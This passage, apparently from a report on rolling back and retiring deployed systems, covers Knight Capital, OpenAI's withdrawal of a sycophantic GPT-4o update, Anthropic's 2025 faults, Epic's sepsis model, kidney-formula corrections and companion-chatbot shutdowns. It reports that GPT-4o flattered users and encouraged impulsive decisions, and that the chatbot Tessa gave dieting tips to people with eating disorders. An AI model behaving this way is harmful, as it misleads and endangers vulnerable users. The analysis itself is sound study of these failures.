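When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. While looking for the cause, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven healthy servers, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, which lost Knight more than $460 million.

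Knight's staff had removed the new code without removing the flag from incoming orders. A provider could make the same mistake with a hosted model. Suppose Larkfield's March update also reversed its priority codes, so that 1 meant urgent instead of routine, and St Anne's changed its booking screen to match. Restoring February's program alone would put urgent patients at the back of the queue. A provider should store and test the weights, system prompt, filters, routing and output format as a set.

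Anthropic's third fault in 2025 had a similar history. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround for an occasional error in how the model chose the next word. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. McAllister explains that the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which affected users once the workaround was gone.

Knight also lacked instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If losses are growing by the minute and nobody understands the cause, suspending the system is usually safer than experimenting on it while it runs, provided there is a fallback.

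### Moving users and checking the result

OpenAI said its rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day. During a gradual rollback like this, some users still have the faulty version, so a complaint does not necessarily mean that the rollback has failed. Support staff therefore need to know which version each user has.

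The provider should then check the code on every server. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An automatic comparison of the code on the eight servers would have found the one that differed.

The check should also cover every model that might share the fault. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said on 9 September that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it reported that the second fault also affected Opus 3, and it rolled that model back too. Engineers also rolled back the same code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault there. This was sensible if they knew that the older code worked, since switching took little effort.

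### Telling users

OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle, so it said little about what had changed. Altman posted on the day of release that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. After the rollback began, the company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and followed it with the detailed account on 2 May. It did not tell users in either document to reconsider advice from the faulty version, including any encouragement to make an impulsive decision.

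Anthropic's notice of 9 September 2025 listed the affected models and dates, so a software company could use it to find and recheck code that Sonnet 4 had written between 29 August and 4 September, when the first fault was at its worst.

The speed of disclosure also matters. Anthropic published its account of the 2026 Claude Code problems on 23 April, seven weeks after the first of the three changes that caused them. That first change lowered the default for how long the model reasons, and Anthropic had explained it inside the product at the time. The second was a bug that its engineers took more than a week to trace. Fortune (2026) reported that the company rejected suggestions that it had not been transparent and pointed to its published account. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which gave them back some of the use they had paid for.

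### Estimating how many people a delay affects

A simple formula gives a rough measure of what delay costs:

people harmed ≈ harm rate × traffic × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

The harm rate is the extra chance that a person is harmed in a day of using the faulty version, compared with the version that would replace it. Traffic is the number of people who use the faulty version each day, and times are in days. The formula counts someone twice if the fault harms them on two days, and it assumes the harm rate stays constant.

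OpenAI gave dates for the GPT-4o case but few clock times. The table's figures are based on two assumptions: each step began or ended at noon, and the company moved users at a steady pace during the release and the rollback. The one-day release and the one-day rollback therefore each count as half a day of full exposure.

| Period in April 2025 | What was happening | Days of full exposure |
|---|---|---|
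| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Release to all users | 0.5 |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 | Detection | 2 |
| Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | Decision, preparation and new system prompt | 1 |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | Rollback | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4 |

More than half of the exposure came before OpenAI had recognised the problem. OpenAI introduced the new prompt around midnight on Sunday, when one of the four days of exposure was left, so even a perfect patch would have prevented only a quarter of the harm. Completing the rollback in an hour instead of a day would have prevented about an eighth. OpenAI could have prevented all of the harm by acting on the testers' doubts before release.

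The number of people harmed is much harder to estimate. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it did not publish how many used the faulty version each day, how well the patch worked, or any harm rate. If 200 million people used that version each day, the four days would amount to 800 million person-days. One extra case of harm per million person-days would then mean 800 people harmed, and one per 100,000 would mean 8,000, but OpenAI has not published enough to show which estimate is closer.

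After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 500 million people, that would be 350,000. This suggests that a very large number of vulnerable people could have encountered the April update. But the estimate doesn't measure how many people the update harmed, because it covers users of a different model and includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

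The share of traffic a fault affects can matter as much as how long the fault lasts. Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days, but for the first 24 it affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if the share had been 16% for all of the remaining six days, the affected requests would have totalled less than 1.2 days of the model's traffic. Staged release deliberately limits a fault's reach by giving a new version to a small share of users first. But the share of requests affected can understate how many people a fault reaches. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server.

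### Preparing for a rollback

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a four-stage process for correcting a deployed model, based on how organisations respond to computer security incidents. During preparation, the developer identifies likely threats, sets triggers for action, assigns authority and arranges fallbacks for customers. During monitoring and analysis, it watches the model's behaviour and use, and passes serious cases to decision-makers. During execution, it makes the correction and notifies customers and regulators. During recovery and follow-up, it repairs the model, restores service and finds out why the fault was not caught earlier.

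One of the hypothetical cases from O'Brien and colleagues shows why developers need to prepare in advance. A company raises the number of requests customers may make per hour, and some customers use the extra capacity to run harmful autonomous programs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical work, such as emergency services. It can make that exception quickly only because it already has a list of those customers. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to state in their contracts that they may impose such restrictions. Some triggers should be automatic, for faults that develop too fast for people to meet and decide, and people should be able to act when the automatic triggers miss something.

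OpenAI was weakest in preparation because it had no release test for sycophancy and no rule that gave weight to its testers' concerns. Anthropic's changes after the Claude Code problems also mostly concern preparation. It promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add gradual releases and soak periods, in which a change runs for a set time before wider release.

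The framework assumes that the developer controls access to the model, so it offers little help with open weights. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more people depended on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. The GPT-4o rollback is only partly reassuring. OpenAI acted within days, even though hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. But it had an earlier version ready, and the service never stopped. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model that August, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

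## Retiring a clinical risk score

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. OpenAI could restore an earlier version when it withdrew its April 2025 update, but a hospital that switches off a risk score often has to rely on staff and simpler rules instead. It may also need to remedy the effects on patients whom the score misjudged. American hospitals have faced the first task with a program that predicts sepsis, and the second with an equation that estimates kidney function.

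### How a score becomes part of hospital work

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals, released a model to predict it. The Epic Sepsis Model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Raising this threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more patients (MedCity News, 2021).

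The Epic sepsis alert at two public hospitals in Houston is a pop-up that interrupts a doctor or nurse who opens the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

Staff then build routines around the score. A nurse may screen the patient at the bedside, a team may discuss high scores when it meets, and a doctor may put the patient on a watchlist or start a standard course of treatment. To retire the score, a hospital has to find each of these uses and decide what will replace it. If it turns off only the pop-up, the system still calculates the score and staff may keep checking it in a list. If it turns off the calculation but leaves the list, staff may mistake a blank or frozen number for a low risk.

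### What the sepsis model caught and missed

The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alert numbers in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and held 35% fewer patients. The study did not test accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses had to respond to all of them.

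A second Michigan study, published in 2021, did test accuracy, using data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With the threshold at 6, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33%.

Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to examine eight people to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they had re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, the number would have risen to 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

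The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

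Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they turn the model on. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the threshold suited a rapid response team but was too low for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

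Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also one of the model's inputs. A score that rises after a doctor has begun treatment looks accurate but doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened, which accounts for much of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the same timing problem in a later analysis of 77,000 patients.

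Epic's best point concerned the 183 septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 patients with an alert. A hospital might fail such patients if it switched the alerts off, though nobody knows how many would have been treated sooner because of an alert. A hospital deciding whether to retire a score needs the number of flagged patients whose treatment was late more than the AUC, because it is the closest available measure of what the score adds to the staff's work.

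The same score can be more useful in a hospital with a good routine for responding to it. MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with the warning displayed. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the hospital's team-based response worked so well that MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the warning on for everyone. She works for the vendor, but a randomised trial is stronger evidence about patient care than any of the accuracy studies. The trial does not show that the score would help in a hospital where nobody has time to respond.

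### A replacement that did not retire the old version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model replaces the first version's single weighted formula with a combination of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients.

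Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the versions fairly, they set thresholds at which each caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Version and setting | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis |
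|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, Houston emergency departments, 2023 (sepsis within six hours of an alert) | not reported | 15% | 8% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 | 60%, by design | 7–14% |
| Version 2, same patients | 0.82–0.92 | 60%, by design | 13–26% |

The studies defined sepsis in different ways, so only the last two rows can be compared directly. Version 2 did better at all four sites, and it also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis. Most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

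The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Epic also advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, a restriction the old version did not have. The researchers therefore had to exclude between 10% and 30% of septic patients, depending on the site. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

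TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. As Epic pointed out, the pooled studies mostly tested its first-generation models, so the figure is a poor guide to version 2, though it remains relevant to the many hospitals that never switched.

In August 2025, three years after version 2 was released, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some hospitals had turned off the old alerts, while doctors at others ignored them. The Houston hospitals began using version 1 in December 2022, after version 2 was available and 18 months after the Michigan study. Ostermayer and colleagues checked a year of visits there and found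 that half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

A new release therefore retires an old score only at hospitals that install the new one and remove the old one. Research on coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, suggests which hospitals do this soonest. *The When and Why of Abandonment* tracked the use of stents in about two million patients at Florida hospitals from 1995 to 2007. Academic medical centres stopped using older stents fastest, both when a better product appeared and when evidence cast doubt on the existing one. For-profit hospitals were quicker than non-profit ones to adopt the better product but no quicker to respond to doubts. The type of hospital mattered more than differences between doctors. If the same holds for software, management has to set a date for retiring a score, because waiting for individual doctors to lose faith in it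 is slow.

### Giving patients back their waiting time

Switching off the sepsis model helps only future patients. When US transplant programmes stopped using race to estimate kidney function, they also made corrections for patients whom the old method had already delayed. That method was a fixed formula, not machine learning, and anyone with a calculator can check it. This made the correction much easier than it would be for a model whose old versions no longer run.

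The formula estimates the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood. Its main input is creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. US patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney. Earlier studies had found higher creatinine in Black people, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The 2009 formula therefore multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier than those of non-Black patients with the same blood test results.

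*Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives both the 2009 formula and its 2021 replacement, which the National Kidney Foundation recommends. For a man whose creatinine, *C*, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, they come down to:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (*C*/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (*C*/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take an invented patient, a Black man of 50 whose creatinine was 3.6 in March 2019.

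| Formula | His eGFR | Creatinine at which a man of 50 reaches an eGFR of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, for Black patients | 21.5 | 3.83 |
| 2009, for everyone else | 18.6 | 3.39 |
| 2021, for everyone | 19.7 | 3.56 |

The old formula kept him from accruing waiting time, while a white man with the same result could have started that day. If he began dialysis in November 2020 and his waiting time dated from then, he had lost 20 months. The last column also shows that the new formula differs from the old one by more than the race term, since a man of 50 who is not Black now has to be slightly sicker than before to qualify.

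The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban corrected the calculation for new candidates but did not change the waiting time of those already registered. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates*, a second order that took effect on 5 January 2023 required every kidney programme to contact all its registered candidates, look for Black candidates who should have qualified earlier, apply for the extra waiting time, and write to candidates again with the result. Each programme had to attest to OPTN by 3 January 2024 that it had done so.

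According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, a programme had to document an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that result.

HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* cites a national study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had been credited with extra waiting time by June 2025. They gained 51,061 years in total. The median gain was 1.7 years, half of the candidates gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and one gained 21.2 years.

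*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes the work at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where staff searched by hand through the records of 274 Black candidates. By the time staff reached their cases, nine candidates had died, 26 had left the list and 26 had received a transplant. Of the remaining 213, 109 gained time, an average of 2.7 years each. The other 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in Northwestern's records. Some may never have qualified, but others had probably had the right blood test at a clinic or emergency department whose records the hospital could not see.

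Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find old results. The case is also a reason to keep a retired score's outputs, since a hospital that had deleted its old eGFR values would have destroyed its patients' proof.

The order appears to have led to more transplants among Black candidates. Khazanchi and colleagues compared trends before and after it, and HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that the rate for this group rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate then gradually fell, but it fell equally among other candidates, so the effect of the correction probably did not wear off. Moving some candidates up the list pushes others down, but the researchers found no significant change in the transplant rate for everyone else.

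Simple before-and-after figures are less informative. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) found that a Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the 2022 ban. The chance rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although the race term had never affected them. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group.

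The correction applied only to people on a waiting list. A high eGFR had also delayed referrals to kidney specialists, and some patients died without being listed. For those who did gain waiting time, moving up the queue did not compensate them for extra years on dialysis.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Hospitals used the kidney formula for over a decade before anyone withdrew it. Faults in AI-enabled medical devices are often found much sooner. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by November 2024 against the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

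Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of the device on patients or their data. Most such devices reach the US market by a route in which the maker must show that the device is similar to an existing product but usually does not have to run a clinical trial. A missing test could plausibly let faults through, but the study cannot establish that it caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may have more users, and so more people to notice a fault.

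The FDA also uses "recall" for repairs that leave a device in service, such as a software patch, so the 182 recalls did not necessarily take 182 systems out of use. A large share of the risk falls in the first year, so a hospital should have its fallback ready on the day it installs a device.

### Whether staff can still manage without the AI

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool. The tool highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After it was introduced, doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool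 arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before doctors had the tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

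The doctors were experienced, so a real loss of skill within three months would be worrying. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate. Either the AI failed to make up for the lost skill, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

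Even if the tool caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less alert because they were used to a screen that pointed things out. Their alertness might return within days of switching the tool off, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Nobody followed the doctors after a permanent switch-off, so the study cannot show which they lost. A hospital can check its own staff cheaply by having them work without the AI at regular intervals and recording the results while the AI is still available.

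### Switching off a score in the right order

The first step is to choose a fallback rule and test it. Going back to the hospital's previous rule may be a mistake. A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital told Aquino that its earlier sepsis alert, which used a short list of general signs of inflammation, went off for nearly every patient. A hospital can run a candidate rule on last year's records and count the cases it would have caught, the alerts it would have produced, and the patients whom only the score being retired found. It should then work out how many staff hours the rule would require on a night shift.

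The hospital next notifies everyone who sees the score, including night staff, temporary nurses and the people who maintain lists and reports. The notice should give the retirement date, the new rule and the name of someone to call. It should also warn staff that the absence of an alert no longer tells them anything about the patient, because a nurse who has worked with the alerts for years may take it as a sign that the patient is fine.

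The hospital can then run the two methods in parallel. Staff follow the fallback, while the old score keeps running, hidden from them. A reviewer checks patients whom only the old score flags, and calls the ward if one seems to be in danger. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied did something similar when they changed versions. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the two could be compared. If the score is doing harm, the hospital should turn off the alerts first and compare the methods afterwards, as Michigan did when its nurses were overwhelmed.

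Monitoring should begin before the score is switched off, to provide a baseline, and it should track more than deaths, which would take too long to reveal a problem. About 10% of the septic patients in the four health systems died in hospital. Suppose a hospital treats 40 septic patients a month, and switching off the score raises the death rate from 10% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the hospital would need about 1,770 patients from before the change and as many from after it. Treating the second group alone would take nearly four years.

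The hospital can detect delays in treatment sooner. If the share of patients who get antibiotics within three hours fell from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 patients from before the retirement and 290 from after it to detect the drop, or a little over seven months of patients in each period. Until then, it has to review late-treated cases one by one. If reviewers find patients whom the old score would have caught in time, the hospital can turn the alerts back on while it repairs the fallback, provided the score is still running. The hospital should therefore remove the calculation last, together with every list and report that displays it.

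## Withdrawing a chatbot that people rely on

A hospital that retires a risk score can ask its nurses to do the work another way, but a person who confides in a chatbot every night may have nobody else to turn to. In the hospital, dependent users and affected persons were mostly different people, whereas a chatbot's user is normally both. The chatbot may be harming the person who would suffer most from losing it, and the provider often can't tell whether keeping it or withdrawing it would do more harm.

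### What users lose

Withdrawing a chatbot most obviously takes a service away from its users. Someone who used a therapy chatbot to get through panic attacks at two in the morning has to find other help at that hour. Users may also lose months of messages and whatever the system had stored about their work, family and moods. For some, the conversations had become a relationship, and they respond to its end much as they would to a break-up or a death.

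A provider can remove one feature of a chatbot and leave the rest. In February 2023 Replika, an app that sells AI companions, removed erotic role-play but kept the companions running. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that users rely on a companion's consistent personality. If it suddenly treats them differently, they can feel they have lost the original companion, even though the app still works.

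Jaime Banks, who studied the 2023 closure of the companion app Soulmate, told Scientific American that users knew their companion was not a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real. Some people also rely on chatbots for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a person who had used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

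### How the closures compare

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. In 20 of them, users did not get adequate notice, and in 22 the company gave no practical help, such as an export of conversations, a refund or a chance to say goodbye. Apart from closures and complete losses of access, the paper includes only changes that drew documented complaints. The counts therefore describe changes that went badly enough for people to notice, and the typical update may be less disruptive.

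| Withdrawal | Notice | What the provider offered | Reported effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Seven weeks later, existing users could return to the earlier companion | More negative posts and more posts about mental health |
| Tessa, 2023 | None | No staffed helpline, because the charity was closing it | Harmful advice before the closure |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | Nothing | Grief, which many users described as a death |
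| Woebot, June 2025 | About two months | Download of conversations until the last day | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None before the launch of GPT-5 | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying subscribers | Grief and protest |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | About four weeks | Two hours of chat a day before the ban | Distressed posts |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth | A larger protest |
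| Doubao's companions, July 2026 | Up to two weeks | Three months to transfer characters to a sister app | Grief, and complaints about the transferred characters |

The table can't show how much users benefit from advance notice, because the products differ too much. Woebot led people through structured exercises, while many Soulmate users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after the chatbot gave users dieting tips, which can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Withdrawing Tessa was the right decision, but the charity was closing its human helpline at the same time, so users also lost the alternative to the chatbot. The charity should have kept the helpline open at least until it had good evidence that Tessa was safe.

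Woebot's closure was much more orderly. The company announced by email in April 2025 that it would retire its therapy app on 30 June. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), users could download their conversations until that day, and the company pledged to anonymise all account data after 31 July. A user who missed the email for two months would have lost their conversations. Anonymising data also falls short of deleting it, because a company can strip names and addresses from a therapy conversation and keep the text, which may still identify someone who described an unusual job or a family tragedy.

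The reason for a closure affects how much notice a provider can give. Woebot's founder told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the product ended because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the US regulator's requirements. A provider closing for that reason can keep the service running for another two months. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the co-founder of another therapy app, Yara AI, closed it because he had decided it was too dangerous. A founder who believes that has much less justification for keeping the app running through a long notice period.

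Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, came under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In response, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) considers the ban necessary but reports that one reaction to it was "absolute hell". Some of these teenagers could also have lied about their age or moved to a less careful app, where neither Character.AI nor its critics would see what happened to them.

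Italy's data protection authority issued an order against Replika over concerns that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by tightening age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide, including for adults. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Restricting only users in Italy, or those whose age was in doubt, would have hurt far fewer people.

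### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the largest case. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints within hours. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

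In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked the restored model. OpenAI had a safety reason for this, but the switching took away much of what the most attached users had campaigned for.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that its newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* converts that share into about 800,000 people. Only paying subscribers had the menu for choosing a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could use it. If one user in 20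 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. None of these figures measures how much those people depended on the model.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to rebuild their companion before the deadline. Wu found that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. People who moved to the API could therefore end up talking to an older model than the one they missed.

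Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February removal, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its way of conversing and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Of the posts with a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access and only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Wu has so far checked only how it sorted the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

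When OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, it also took away users' ability to choose between models. Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found signs of emotional attachment in 27% and of reliance for work in 13%. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This is a weak result because the first group is so small, but it fits the demands that Wu recorded later. A clear explanation and a temporary option to keep the old model might have prevented some of the anger, though probably not the grief.

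A member of OpenAI's technical staff made matters worse by writing on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. A provider can hold that opinion of a model and still tell employees not to say it to people who are grieving.

### What studies of grief have found

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who rated themselves closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Both groups came from places where enthusiasts gather, and the second survey measured what people expected to feel.

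De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums before the company removed erotic role-play with 9,721 posts from the weeks after. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, but total posting quadrupled, so the negative share rose only from about 25% to 38%. Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems went from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. This fivefold rise in share is very imprecise because it starts from only four posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the study as the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health, but De Freitas and colleagues say that the forum data cannot establish causation.

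Their experiment gives firmer evidence about cause, although participants only imagined the losses. They asked 320 users of companion apps to picture an update and randomly varied what it did. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when the companion turned cold, and 39 when the company also let users return to the old version. With no change to the companion, it averaged 8, or 16 if the company offered a way back, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. In a further experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's command of language raised mourning from 14 to 21. Users can evidently feel a loss even when the new model is better, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.

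The AI companion app Soulmate shut down completely, and its users had about a week to prepare, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Banks posted a request on their forum, and 58 users answered open questions in the days around the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another service. A few were only disappointed, Banks told Syracuse University.

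Do and colleagues studied 19 disruptions using about seven million Reddit posts and comments, written from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes in general mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as a disruption began. The response was worse on several measures when the change cut off a way of relating to the companion, and when the company gave no practical help with the transition.

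This is the broadest evidence available, but the measurements came from software that looked for language typical of forums on depression, suicide and similar subjects. It could classify a post saying that a company had "killed" someone's companion as suicidal when the writer was only angry. The study also ends after two weeks, so it can't distinguish temporary distress from a lasting illness.

### What self-selected samples can show

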